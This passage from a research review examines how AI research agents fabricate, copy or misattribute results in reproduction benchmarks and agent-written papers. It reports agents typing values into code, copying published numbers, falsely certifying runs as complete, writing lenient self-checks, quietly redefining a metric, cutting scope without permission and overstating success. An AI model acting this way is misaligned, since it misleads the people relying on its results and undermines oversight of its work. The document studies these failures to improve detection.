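ScientistOne has a similar case. One task was to rearrange a table so that neighbouring rows begin with the same text, which lets a language model process them faster. In one of three attempts, the system's code used a different column order for different blocks of rows and then restored the original column names, which left values under the wrong headings. The scoring program counted rows and characters but didn't check the headings. Meng and colleagues got the reported score when they reran the code, and only one of five LLM judges flagged the trick.

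Even when the experiment is sound, the conclusion may not follow from it. Kosmos analysed brain chemistry in cooled mice and found higher levels of certain nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. It concluded that the brain was recycling old material instead of making new nucleotides, because nucleotide levels didn't correlate with the levels of their raw ingredients. But the dataset recorded only the amount of each substance, and measuring how fast the brain makes nucleotides requires data over time. Mitchener and colleagues therefore say that Kosmos can't definitively rule out new production, even though its correlations came from a real analysis.

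## Invented output files in reproduction benchmarks

Developers who build their own writing system can control how results get into the report. Most reproduction benchmarks require results in a set format but leave it to the agent to decide how to fill it in. *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that filled data files with values their simulations never produced. The files met the format requirements, so those requirements did not prevent the fabrication.

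### Thirty physics papers

Each of the 30 tasks in PRBench starts from a published physics paper whose main results come from a simulation or another substantial calculation. More than 20 research groups at Peking University proposed the papers, in fields ranging from nuclear physics to quantum optics. A paper qualified only if it explained its method in enough detail to follow without other sources, had enough figures or tables to check (typically 5 to 10), and needed no more than a few hours of computing. Before any agent tried, experts reproduced each paper and saved their results as reference data.

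The agent received a task description and the paper, including its images. It had to write the program from scratch and hand in an analysis of the method, the code, and the data behind the figures as CSV files, which are plain-text tables with named columns. Qiu and colleagues tested six agents, three times on each task. A grading agent, which could see the experts' program and reference data, then scored the work:

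overall = 0.05 × method + 0.30 × code + 0.60 × data + 0.05 × completeness

"Method" measures whether the agent identified the right formulas and algorithms, and "code" measures whether its program implements them correctly. "Data" measures how well the submitted numbers match the reference data, and "completeness" measures whether all the required files are there.

| Agent | Method (%) | Code (%) | Data (%) | Completeness (%) | Overall (%) |
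| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex | 78.0 | 43.0 | 21.0 | 92.0 | 34.0 |
| OpenCode with GPT-5.3-Codex | 72.0 | 36.0 | 16.0 | 90.0 | 28.5 |
| OpenCode with Kimi K2.5 | 61.9 | 22.0 | 11.4 | 80.6 | 20.6 |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek V3.2 | 63.2 | 19.3 | 8.9 | 84.2 | 18.5 |
| OpenCode with Minimax 2.7 | 55.6 | 16.3 | 10.0 | 86.0 | 18.0 |
| OpenCode with GLM-5 | 50.5 | 18.8 | 10.6 | 67.0 | 17.9 |

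No agent fully reproduced any paper, which required scoring above 90% on all four measures. The agents submitted most of the required files, but the numbers in them rarely matched the reference data.

Wrong numbers can also have ordinary causes. In one task, the program was missing a factor of *i* (the square root of −1), which turned an entire set of results into "not a number" entries. Qiu and colleagues report fabrication in "several tasks" but give no rate, so it is unclear how much of the low accuracy comes from invented data.

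### From a failed run to a finished file

The cases they describe follow the same sequence:

1. The agent writes plausible simulation code, which then crashes, doesn't settle on an answer, or runs too slowly.
2. The agent doesn't look for the cause. It writes the CSV files using a simplified formula, a curve fitted by hand or values typed into the code.
3. The files meet the format requirements, so the task looks complete to anyone who opens only the files.

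The instructions explicitly banned hard-coded outputs. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the agents forgot this rule over many rounds of writing and debugging. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, and pressure to deliver something would lead to the same files. Repeating the ban just before the agent writes its output could help separate the two explanations. If fabrication then fell sharply, forgetting would be the more likely cause.

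Values from the simplified formulas are a borderline case of fabrication, because a program did calculate them. They become fabricated results when the agent presents them as simulation output. An agent that wrote "the simulation failed, so these values come from an approximation" would have reported honestly, even if the approximation was poor.

Qiu and colleagues classify a similar case as an implementation error. The task was to model atomic nuclei with equations in which the particles and the forces on them depend on each other, but the agent solved a simpler equation with fixed forces. The nuclear radii and total binding energies were reasonably accurate, but the energies of single particles were off by 6 to 14 MeV, and the tolerance was 0.5 MeV. The agent changed the method, but it did submit what its program computed.

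Agents invented data even though the experts had excluded papers that lacked essential details. The remaining papers still only partly specified some numerical details, such as starting values and stopping rules, and the agents tended to fill these gaps with generic choices. Structured inputs that supplied these details might therefore have prevented some of the failed runs, but not those caused by bugs or slow programs.

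### The figures that bypassed the simulation

The most detailed example involves the density matrix renormalization group (DMRG), a method for calculating how a chain of interacting quantum particles behaves. If each particle can point up or down, a chain of 40 has about a trillion (2⁴⁰) possible configurations. DMRG makes the problem manageable by keeping only the most important states. It first builds the chain up to its full length, a stage called the warmup, then sweeps back and forth along it to improve the result.

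The agent's program seemed to have all of these parts, but the sweeping stage only repeated the warmup, so it never improved anything. The scripts that produced the figure data didn't use the simulation. They calculated smooth curves from an exponential decay formula with hard-coded decay constants. In several key figures, the values were wrong by orders of magnitude.

An error that large can come from a formula that looks reasonable. Suppose a quantity falls with distance *x* as e^(−*x*/10), but the agent types 5 instead of 10. At a distance of 5, the true value is 0.61 and the agent's is 0.37. At 50, the true value is 0.0067 and the agent's is 0.000045, about 150 times too small. Both curves fall smoothly towards zero, so someone without the true values would have little reason to doubt the invented one.

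In other failed attempts at DMRG, agents didn't invent results. When they couldn't get the method to work, they often switched to an exact calculation that keeps every configuration. This can give correct values for very short chains, but it quickly becomes too slow for the lengths in the paper. A file with results for only the short chains would have been incomplete but not fabricated.

### Why the format was no safeguard

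A required format specifies the file names, the columns and perhaps the points at which the agent must report a value. The agent can use a formula to invent all of these values, to as many decimal places as required. A program that checks the format can confirm that the values are present, but it can't determine from the file how they were produced.

Required fields can encourage agents to invent values, as with the five-run average in the photograph example. A format check alone would reject a file that honestly left fields blank and accept one completed with invented values.

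In PRBench, an agent gained little by inventing data. Completeness counts for only 5% of the score, and data that don't match the reference values get almost no credit on the part that makes up 60%. But the agents couldn't see the scoring rules, so the small reward couldn't discourage them. If they did respond to an incentive, they probably learned the habit in training.

A format can also give the agent an acceptable way to report failure. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) does this in a task about light reflected from a grating. If the simulation doesn't show a feature clearly enough to measure, the agent must leave it unresolved and may not substitute a value from the paper or an invented one. PRBench's agents ignored a similar ban, so the option to leave a value unresolved may matter more than the prohibition, but nobody has tested the two separately.

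### What hidden reference values can and can't reveal

PRBench's graders compared the submitted files with the hidden reference data and read the code to see where the values came from.

The comparison shows that a file is wrong, but not why. In a task about shaping laser pulses, the agent left out a step that reorders the data, which shifted the pulse by 500 femtoseconds and made every intensity in the output practically zero. Judged only by its distance from the reference data, this file would look as suspicious as the DMRG curves.

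A grader can distinguish a faulty calculation from invented output by reading the code. The grader finds the script that wrote the submitted file and checks whether it uses results from the simulation. In the laser task, the file came from a real calculation with a mistake in it, while in the DMRG task it came from a formula and some typed-in constants.

Qiu and colleagues also report that fabrication is strongly correlated with very low data accuracy, though they give no coefficient. The correlation may partly reflect how the graders found the cases. Graders are more likely to check the code closely when a file is wrong by a factor of 100 than when it matches the reference data. Invented values close to the truth would score high on accuracy, and graders might never suspect them.

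An agent in PRBench had the images from the paper, so it could have produced such values by reading points off a published curve and fitting a formula to them. It might also have reproduced a well-known result from its training data or guessed well.

### How often a guess is right

In *ReplicationBench*, Ye, Yuan and colleagues (2025) measured how far agents could get by guessing. Their benchmark has 111 tasks from 20 astrophysics papers, most written by one of the relevant paper's own authors. One task is to count the stars in a catalogue that meet four conditions, and the correct answer is 864,268. The agent enters its numbers in a fixed structure, and a program checks whether they fall within a set tolerance of the published values. The researchers removed those values from the text and took out the figures.

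In early runs, experts noticed that agents sometimes fabricated answers, for example by writing programs with a "best-guess fallback" value. Ye and colleagues then took away the tools for running code and required the models to answer every task anyway. Depending on the model, 1.8% to 8.3% of the answers were correct.

These rates are low, but so were the scores with all the tools available. OpenAI's o3 averaged 16% when it could run code and about 8% when it couldn't. A match with the reference value is therefore weaker evidence of a real calculation than it seems. This doesn't mean that half of o3's normal score came from guessing, because the answers that are easy to guess may also be easy to compute.

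Copying was a larger problem. When the researchers left the published values in the papers, some agents scored at least 15–20% higher because they copied values instead of computing them, often after several failed attempts. The sequence is the same as in PRBench, but the copied output matches the reference value.

After improving the prompts and the masking, Ye and colleagues saw no evidence of guessing or cheating in their final runs. They say a language model instructed to look for guessing easily catches most cases, but they give no detection rate. In describing how agents failed, they still mention occasional fallback answers and false claims about how an agent obtained a result, such as by "visual inspection". They don't say whether these examples come from the early or final runs.

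### Deleting the files and running the code again

Wu and colleagues use a different safeguard in PAPERBENCHX, which has 93 tasks in areas including antennas, optical chips, chemistry and robotics. Many of them require specialised simulation software. The agents can see the published values. When an agent finishes, the evaluator deletes all the agent's output files, restores only its programs and other source material in a clean environment, and reruns everything without internet access. Only files from this second run count as evidence.

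This exposes a CSV file that the agent typed by hand, because no program will recreate it. It also excludes results saved from an earlier run, which may be real but which nobody can verify. But the rerun alone wouldn't have exposed the DMRG curves, because the script would have calculated the same values from the same formula every time.

The evaluator therefore also requires evidence from inside the simulation. A result needs the raw output and the analysis that derives the result from it, and a claim that a calculation converged needs a record of the convergence. To test these rules, Wu and colleagues gave the evaluator deliberately faulty submissions, some with incomplete simulation logs and others with one configuration's output copied and presented as the result for another. In the ARA experiment, one agent reported identical accuracies for every configuration, which would look much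 like this copied output. Wu and colleagues don't report how many invented results the evaluator found in the agents' real submissions.

The logs can also provide evidence that an agent with wrong results did not fabricate them. In a task on an eight-element smartphone antenna, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 both ran the required simulations but failed to reproduce the paper's central result, scoring 43.5% and 41.3% respectively. The logs for Opus 5 show that the simulation software refined its model over several passes until the result changed very little, so the failure looks like a modelling error rather than fabrication.

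Even current agents rarely completed a task under these conditions. The best, GPT-6 Astra, passed the threshold for full reproduction on 13 of the 93 tasks, and no agent passed it on 71 of them. This still leaves many failed calculations that an agent might cover up.

### Following each number back to a run

In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) come closest to giving a rate. They selected 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, and picked one result from each for agents to reproduce. For one paper, the result was an accuracy of 79.42% at classifying satellite images. Because the agent had the paper and knew which result to aim for, a matching number counted as a reproduction only if it came from an experiment the agent had run itself.

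Claude Sonnet 5 audited the logs and output files and traced each reported number to the run that produced it. If an agent had copied the number from the paper, typed it into the code or substituted some other value, the score was zero. The auditor's verdicts on whether a run had reproduced the result agreed fairly well with those of human graders who hadn't seen them (F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement). This agreement doesn't measure how well the auditor detects invented numbers, since most failed runs failed for other reasons.

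Each of four agents attempted every paper once, and the auditor confirmed 73 of the 400 runs as reproductions. A language model assigned most runs a main outcome or cause of failure. In nine runs, or about 2%, the agent reported a number that came with the original researchers' files instead of measuring it. In 38 runs, it measured the wrong model or file from that material, so the result was misattributed. The most common error, in 63 runs, was rebuilding the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers.

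The true rate of fabrication could be higher than 2%. Each run received only one label, so an invented number could be hidden in a run that failed mainly for another reason. Salunkhe and colleagues say the fabrication label applies only when the original researchers released code, so it may not cover numbers copied from the paper itself. Because of the cost, they didn't test any models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

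The agents' own reports were often wrong, sometimes overstating their success and sometimes understating it. At the end of a run, each agent filled in a structured report, stating whether it believed it had reproduced the result. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 successes, but the auditor confirmed only 10. DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19, fewer than the 27 the auditor confirmed. Overall, agents claimed success in 128 of the 359 usable reports. They often reported failure when the form let them, though the study had no comparison group without the form.

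### What each check would miss

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, reduces replication benchmarks to whether the code runs, whether the output matches, and whether the work satisfies the grading criteria. The last check depends on what the criteria include, and in PRBench and RECLAIM they include where the numbers came from. The table compares running the code and matching the output with tracing a value through the code and logs.

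| What the agent submits | Does the output match? | Does the code run again from scratch? | Does the value come from the claimed run? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented file with no program behind it, far from the truth | Marked wrong | Caught | Caught |
| Invented formula in a script, far from the truth | Marked wrong | Missed | Caught |
| Invented or copied value in a script, close to the truth | Missed | Missed | Caught |
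| Real result from a program with a serious bug | Marked wrong | Passes | Passes |
| Real result, chosen because it fits | May pass | Passes | Passes |

The last column applies only if the checker finds and understands the relevant line of code. This is easy when a script contains only a formula, but harder when a long program runs a real simulation and then silently replaces a few of its values.

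Selective reporting, in the bottom row, can also affect reproduction studies. Alizadeh and colleagues found that subtle changes to the prompt could lead agents to try different analyses in search of one that confirmed the expected finding. A log that keeps abandoned attempts, like the one Yin and colleagues propose, could reveal such a search.

The few available rates can't be compared directly. RECLAIM's 2% covers cases where copied numbers were the main reason a run failed. The 13% from Kohler and colleagues' social science study may include false alarms, and the 10% from the ARA experiment (3 of 30 runs) relies on a single judge. The studies also differ in their models, their tasks and how much of the answer the agent could see.

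All of these rates cover only what agents finally submitted, so they miss results that an agent system invented along the way but left out of the submission. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, one agent coordinated several others and was instructed to double-check their work. The researchers reviewed the agents' raw output and code and found five cases in which a subordinate agent had made up or misrepresented a result. The coordinating agent caught all five, and none appeared in the final drafts.

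## Audits of complete papers written by agents

Unlike a reproduction benchmark, new research has no published result to check against, so an auditor has to compare the agent's finished paper with its code and logs. In the largest such audit in this report, 114 of 135 papers failed an integrity check. Every agent had worked from structured material, including a rule that each number must trace to a log. The check covered much more than fabricated results, and no agents worked without the structured material for comparison.

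### What peer review misses

Developers have often tested research agents by sending their papers to conferences. AI Scientist-v2, for example, wrote three manuscripts for a workshop in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Acceptance is weak evidence that a paper's results are real. As *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* points out, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS asks reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but not to verify every line. Decisions also vary between reviewers. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. And because generating papers costs little, a developer can submit many and announce only the acceptances, which is a form of selective reporting.

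MLR-Bench (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) used language models to review agent-written papers on 201 topics taken from conference workshops. Lee and colleagues cite it as finding "fabricated or invalidated results" in roughly 80% of its coding-agent tasks. That figure is a share of tasks, not of individual reported numbers. It can also include results that a program computed but that are invalid because of a bug, so the share of tasks with invented results may be well below 80%.

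### Fifteen open problems

For *Into the Unknown*, Lee and colleagues asked scientists to say in advance what a good paper would have to contain. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to existing papers in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Some tasks were to beat an existing method, and about half were exploratory, such as finding out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. The exploratory tasks required the agent to first work out which experiment would answer the question.

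Each agent received the original paper as plain text, the code and data in separate folders, and a detailed task specification. For a task on simulating plasma with a quantum chip, the agent had to write down its method in a time-stamped plan before the validation runs and get its baseline results from its own runs. The specification for a materials task listed the possible outcomes, from "substantial" improvement to "regression", so an agent with a disappointing result had a category to report it under.

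The specifications also needed correcting. Claude Opus 5 drafted them and the grading criteria, and the scientists then made 112 edits. One draft asked for an improvement on the "vast majority" of five test functions, which the final version changed to at least four.

The agents had no time limit and could use the internet. Six tasks came with eight high-end GPUs. Whenever an agent stopped, the researchers restarted it and had it check its own work, for up to five rounds. An agent that noticed that an experiment was missing could therefore usually have run it, unlike an agent with a deadline or a small budget.

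### How one failed criterion fails a paper

The LLM judge, GPT-6 Astra, graded every submission four times against criteria for integrity, completeness of the required material, and whether the work met the scientist's standard. A submission passed a criterion if at least three of the four judgments were favourable. To pass the integrity check, it had to pass every integrity criterion.

Under this rule, a paper can fail because of a few small faults. If an agent has an independent 95% chance of passing each of 20 criteria, its chance of passing all of them is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The table therefore also shows how many papers passed at least 90% of the integrity criteria.

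| Agent | Integrity criteria passed (%) | Papers passing at least 90% of criteria (of 15) | Papers passing all criteria (of 15) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8 | 13 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7 | 9 | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4 | 0 | 0 |
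| GLM-5.3 | 54.4 | 0 | 0 |

The strict rule affects only the three best agents. Claude Opus 5.5 passed slightly more criteria than GPT-5.6 Sol but had fewer perfect papers, presumably because its failures were spread over more papers. If the threshold were lowered to 90%, only ten of the 114 failed papers would pass, none of them among the 90 papers by the other six agents.

No submission met all three conditions. Only one, by GPT-6 Astra, passed the integrity check and also contained everything the specification required.

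GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and the best-scoring agent, and another OpenAI model came second in the strict count, so the judge may have favoured work that resembled its own. Lee and colleagues compared its verdicts with the opinions of scientists who read some of the papers, and the two agreed on all 41 points about whether a paper had met its research goal. But the scientists were asked about the research goal, weaknesses and quality of the papers, not whether the numbers matched the logs, so their agreement doesn't show that the integrity verdicts were right.

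### How many of the failures were fabrications?

Lee and colleagues sorted the problems in the 114 failed papers into seven overlapping categories. The last column of the table compares these categories with the faults defined at the start.

| Category | Papers | Is it a fabricated result? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The paper and the code don't match | 90 | Not necessarily: the numbers may be real but the method misdescribed |
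| Reported numbers contradict the evidence | 85 | Possibly, but they may also be misattributed, outdated or miscopied |
| The paper claims work that the agent didn't complete | 68 | Yes, if it also reports a result of that work |
| The agent used held-out test data during development | 23 | No: the result is real but probably too optimistic |
| Comparisons or conclusions are misleading | 21 | Usually not, though this can include selective reporting |
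| Baseline results are wrong | 15 | Possibly |
| Typed-in results appear as computed ones | 2 | Yes |

If the judge was right about these papers, at least two of the 114 contain a fabricated result. The categories don't allow an exact count, but the true number is probably much higher, because half of all submissions claimed work the agent hadn't completed. The typed-in values that PRBench's graders found in several physics tasks were either rare here or rarely recognised by the judge.

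The integrity condition also covers unverifiable claims, so a missing log could count against a paper whose numbers are all genuine, as it could in the audit of XCIENTIST.

Four papers by GPT-6 Astra, the best agent, failed the integrity check, but the counts by category contain only two entries for it. Perhaps the other two papers failed on evenly split votes, with no clear violation to classify.

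### Claims that ran ahead of the work

The agents' activity records show how some false claims arose. GLM-5.3 had to reproduce four reference calculations before studying the effect of noise on a quantum algorithm. While the first was still running, it described its plan as finished work, writing in a file that all four "were run" and that it had checked them against the original data. The first calculation's answer was then wrong by 2.48 radians, when the largest possible error for an angle is about 3.14.

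In another case, the false claim probably didn't change any numbers. Claude Opus 4.8 compared five ways of choosing measurement points and was supposed to repeat each with ten random seeds. One method, a fixed grid, involves no randomness, so the agent sensibly ran it only once per test function. But it then declared its logs complete for "all 5 methods × 5 functions × 10 seeds", just after listing files that showed one grid run. Someone auditing the paper for honesty would object to this claim, even though checking the accuracy of the numbers would reveal no error.

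The same model also filled in table entries for runs that never took place. Its task was to adapt a quantum simulation to chips where each qubit connects only to its neighbours, and to test the result on four problems and two chip layouts. On the first layout, it ran two of the problems and found that its method produced the same circuit as the ordinary method. It skipped the other two, which needed more computation, and copied their entries from runs of the ordinary method. Its checking program listed all eight combinations of problem and layout but tested only the four on the second layout, and the agent recorded all eight as passes.

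The copied values are misattributed results under the definitions used here, because they came from runs of a different method. They may well be correct, and the agent disclosed the shortcut in its log of attempts. Stating their source in the table would make them a legitimate estimate.

DeepSeek V4 Pro reported a number when the correct answer was that none existed. It had to find the smallest number of measurements at which an estimate came within a set tolerance of the correct value. In the harder setting, the average error was 1.295 with 30,000 measurements and 1.288 with a million, both far outside the tolerance, so more measurements weren't going to help. When the agent noticed that its program would return no value, it changed the definition to the smallest number at which repeated estimates agreed with each other, and the program returned 30,000. That number comes from real data,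 but the estimates agree on a wrong answer.

The 30,000 figure would pass a provenance check because a program computed it from the right runs. To reject it, the checker would also need the original definition, which was in this task's specification.

Kimi K3 misdescribed its own plan. It had committed to testing whether a plasma simulation that needed less computation matched published results to within 0.35. When the difference turned out to be 0.85, the plan called for one adjustment and a second test, but the agent switched to comparing only the general trend and called this its "pre-registered fallback rule". A time-stamped plan can expose such a change, but only if someone compares it with the paper.

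### Three explanations

To find out why the submissions fell short, Lee and colleagues examined 64 activity records for three behaviours that they had chosen in advance.

The auditors found lenient self-checking in 58 of the 64 papers. Claude Fable 5, for instance, planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two sizes, but its launch script left out all four at the smaller size. The model built its completion checker from the same script, so the checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete while four planned runs were missing. The list of runs was structured but incomplete, and every later check repeated the omission.

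In 34 records, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement but documented the problem instead of fixing it. The researchers call this insufficient backtracking. It can explain why a paper doesn't meet a scientist's standard, but it doesn't explain fabrication well, because documenting a shortfall is often honest. GPT-5.6 Sol's method missed its efficiency target and did worse than the baseline on all three additional materials. After many attempts to improve the method, the agent based the paper on those results.

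In 21 records, the agent reduced the scope of the work without permission. In one, the task required an image-processing experiment with 64 filters. GLM-5.3 estimated that the full set of runs would take 30 hours, so it used 16 filters and fewer, smaller images, although it had no deadline. This failure to do the task became a false claim when GLM-5.3 certified that the required experiment had passed.

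Lenient self-checking is the behaviour most closely connected with false claims, and the differences between agents are consistent with this link. It appeared in 6 of the 12 records from GPT-5.6 Sol and in all 52 from the other models. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the only agent in this sample with any papers that passed the integrity check.

The sample is described as spanning all nine agents, but the published list contains only seven. It omits GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which wrote 15 of the 21 papers that passed, so it is unclear whether these two agents check their work more strictly or just make fewer mistakes. The labels also involve judgment. Claude Opus 5 proposed them, three researchers reviewed each one, and at least one of the three disagreed in 36 of 192 cases.

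Agents don't seem to have done better on the integrity criteria when they spent longer on a paper. Among papers by the same agent, the rank association between time spent and performance on these criteria was −0.02 (95% interval −0.20 to 0.18). GPT-5.6 Sol typically finished in 2.9 hours and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 19.5.

### Everyone had the same structure

*Into the Unknown* shows that a structured workspace and an explicit rule aren't enough to make most agents' papers trustworthy. It can't show whether the workspace and rule helped, because all nine agents received the same kind of material, with no comparison group. Agents given only a paper and a one-sentence request might have made even more false claims, or they might have made fewer because they wouldn't have had a long list of required experiments to falsely claim they had run.

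The choice of agent evidently matters a great deal, even when the structure of the inputs stays the same. The number of papers that passed ranged from none to 11 of 15, depending on the agent. Some of this variation may come from the software around each model, which also differed, or from the judge.

The results also suggest that requiring a structured record doesn't guarantee that the agent will produce one. The specifications called for items such as a time-stamped plan, separate training logs for each seed and a record of attempted work, but the required files or records were inadequate in 128 of the 135 submissions. Software around the model handled part of the record-keeping in data-to-paper and Jr. AI Scientist, whereas *Into the Unknown* left record-keeping to the agents, who did it about as unreliably as their other tasks.

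A test of whether structured inputs reduce fabrication could reuse the 15 tasks. One group of agents would receive the current specification, and another would receive the same information as continuous prose. A third could receive the specification without the rule that numbers must trace to logs, which would separate the effect of the format from the effect of the rule. The researchers would need to count false claims per paper, because the six weaker agents failed every time and a pass rate of zero can't fall further if a format makes things worse.

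### Two rejected papers without invented results

A much smaller study had different findings. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, an agent worked on the central question of a machine-learning paper that wasn't yet public, and the paper's original authors reviewed the result. The researchers call this a shadow evaluation. They ran two, both with Claude Opus 4.8, and gave the agent six days and $3,000 for model use, plus GPU credits.

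The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small datasets that they had invented or selected by hand, then presented weak negative results as substantial findings. They abandoned their most ambitious goals within ten hours and spent less than half of the budget for model use. They also ignored explicit instructions, including a page limit. A second attempt at one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways.

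These are serious errors of judgment, but the coordinating agent caught the results that its subordinate agents made up or misrepresented, so none of those results reached the final drafts.

The agents also responded to criticism differently from Jr. AI Scientist, which invented ablations when reviewers asked for them. Here the agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and the agents' own review never recommended acceptance. They mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings. This didn't rescue the research, but it was more honest than inventing experiments.

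*Into the Unknown* also tested Claude Opus 4.8. All 15 of the model's papers failed the integrity check, and nine falsely reported work as completed. The two studies don't necessarily conflict. In the shadow evaluations, the coordinating agent's checks may have prevented some false claims. The standards also differed, since a paper in *Into the Unknown* failed if it didn't match its code, even if every number was real.

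The sample is also only two papers. Even if half of all such papers contained an invented result, there would be a one in four chance that neither of these did. The shadow evaluations show that an agent can write a bad paper without inventing its results, but not how often this happens.

### Reports without experiments

Deep-research agents, which search the web and write reports, also fabricate, although they usually run no experiments. In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues at the phone maker OPPO analysed about 1,000 such reports. They built FINDER, a set of 100 tasks, and DEFT, a classification of failures. Five language models proposed types of failure, which the researchers and human experts refined into 14.

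The most common type of failure was "strategic content fabrication", which means terms, methods or references that look professional but have no factual support. It made up 18.95% of all recorded failures, but the share of reports containing fabrications could be higher or lower. If 100 reports had 200 failures between them, about 38 would be fabrications, and these could be in 38 different reports or in only ten. The word "strategic" also implies intent, which can't be determined from a finished report.

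Failure to gather enough outside information was the next most common problem, at 16.30%. The two problems tended to occur together, which fits the idea that agents fill gaps in their material. The correlation doesn't establish this, though, since harder tasks might cause both.

FINDER also allows a rough comparison of brief and detailed instructions, because its tasks expand those in an earlier benchmark with explicit requirements for length, scope and presentation. Most systems' citations became less accurate with the longer instructions. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the new tasks demand denser reasoning and stricter checking of sources. The decline can't be attributed to structure, since the instructions changed in content as well as form, but even with more detailed instructions, the systems still cited sources that didn't support their claims.

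The Decoder's news report on the study, *AI research agents would rather make up facts*, gives two examples. One system wrote that an investment fund had returned exactly 30.2% a year for 20 years. The data aren't public, so it probably invented the figure. Another listed 24 references and claimed to have verified them all, but several of the links were dead.

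## Tracing single numbers back to the run that produced them

Lee and colleagues found 85 papers whose numbers contradicted the evidence, but their audit didn't establish where those numbers came from. Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced individual numbers in a sample of the same papers. Most of the numbers that lacked proper support appeared in the agent's files as results of a different experiment, metric or run. Misattribution therefore seems more common than invention among the numbers they checked. But they didn't check every kind of claim, and an invented number can match something in the files by coincidence.

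### Which integrity criteria the papers failed

Alfaqeeh and colleagues collected the benchmark judge's 2,376 final verdicts on integrity criteria and sorted the 469 failures by what each criterion checked.

| What the criterion checks | Failed (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Whether the paper matches the code | 52 |
| Whether numbers trace to recorded outputs | 38 |
| Whether the paper discloses what the agent held fixed | 32 |
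| Whether the agent followed the method it had stated in advance | 27 |
| Whether the claimed work took place | 26 |
| Whether the baseline is honest | 8 |
| Whether the agent reported results selectively | 5 |
| Whether the code contains hard-coded values | 1 |
| Whether the agent used outside code | 1 |

In many of the mismatches, the agent did something close to what the paper describes. One paper claims 400 training epochs (passes through the training data), but the logs show 320. Another claims ten seeds when only nine ran, and a third describes a term in a physical model that the final simulation never used.

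The extra 80 epochs and the tenth seed were still never run, so a strict reader could count them as fabrication. The 1% figure for hard-coded values also depends on the judge finding them in the code, which may be difficult in a large project.

### Where 256 numbers came from

Alfaqeeh and colleagues then drew 18 papers and labelled 256 numbers from 17 of them; the other had no usable numbers. For each number, the annotator saw the surrounding text or table labels and the three closest matches from the agent's result files, and could open other files.

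| Label | Meaning | Numbers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Traceable | The files give this value for the quantity the paper describes | 158 |
| Wrong source | The value occurs only for a different experiment, metric, run, dataset or statistic | 47 |
| Not found | Nothing in the available files supports the value | 6 |
| Not a claim | The number is a setting, or the software extracted it by mistake | 45 |

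Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) had the wrong source. The sample deliberately included many numbers that an automatic checker had already certified. After weighting the labels to represent all the eligible numbers in the sampled papers, Alfaqeeh and colleagues put the wrong-source share at 81%.

They give an example of each recurring pattern:

| Pattern | In the paper | In the agent's files |
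| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong statistic | An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | A standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.0453 from a different ablation |
| Wrong method | A fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The fidelity of the baseline |
| Wrong aggregation | An average error over three seeds | The error for one seed, or a different type of error |
| Wrong condition | An error of 0.144 for a control experiment | An error of 0.1437 for a different version of the method |
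| Unrelated line | An overhead factor of 1.57 | A step that took 1.57 seconds |
| Setting | A result of 0.1000 | A configuration value |

The first four patterns are plausible reporting mistakes, because the agent had several similar results and the paper gives the wrong one. The 1.57 is harder to explain this way, because an agent is unlikely to have mistaken a timing for an overhead factor. The match may well be a coincidence, which would leave the number's real origin unknown.

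Of the six numbers that annotators couldn't find, some were quoted from earlier papers, some seemed to be calculations the agent did while writing and never saved, and some had no apparent source. *Paper Pilot* (2026), a proposal for linking manuscripts to their evidence, would separate the quoted numbers from the others. It allows evidence from the literature to support a background figure but requires evidence from the paper's own experiments for a newly reported measurement.

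Both annotators were co-authors on the study. The second labelled 48 of the numbers without seeing the first annotator's labels, and the two agreed on 93.8% of them (a Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). These figures include four labels that the first annotator had changed after an AI-assisted check against the written rules. Before the changes, kappa was 0.75.

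The first annotator was less consistent on the earlier part of the sample. They relabelled 20 of those numbers without seeing the original labels and chose the same label 75% of the time. Every change was towards "wrong source", so the original labels may slightly understate misattribution.

### How the checker links a number to a result

Labelling thousands of numbers by hand is too slow, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that does part of it. The program uses no language model and gives the same result whenever it is run on the same input.

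The program first extracts every number with a decimal point, a percent sign or a scientific exponent. It skips whole numbers, which are mostly counts and years, and the evaluation also leaves out numbers with only one significant digit. As context, the program keeps the surrounding 160 characters for a number in the text, and the row label, column heading and caption for a number in a table.

It then collects every value from the agent's machine-written result files, along with the words that identify it, such as the file path, the column heading or the rest of a log line. It ignores bulk data, such as lists of more than 20 numbers, because a reported average rarely comes from a raw data dump.

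A reported value *v* with *d* decimal places matches a stored value *u* if *u* rounds to it:

|*u* − *v*| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ

For percentages, the program also tries multiplying the stored value by 100, so that 8.04% matches 0.0804.

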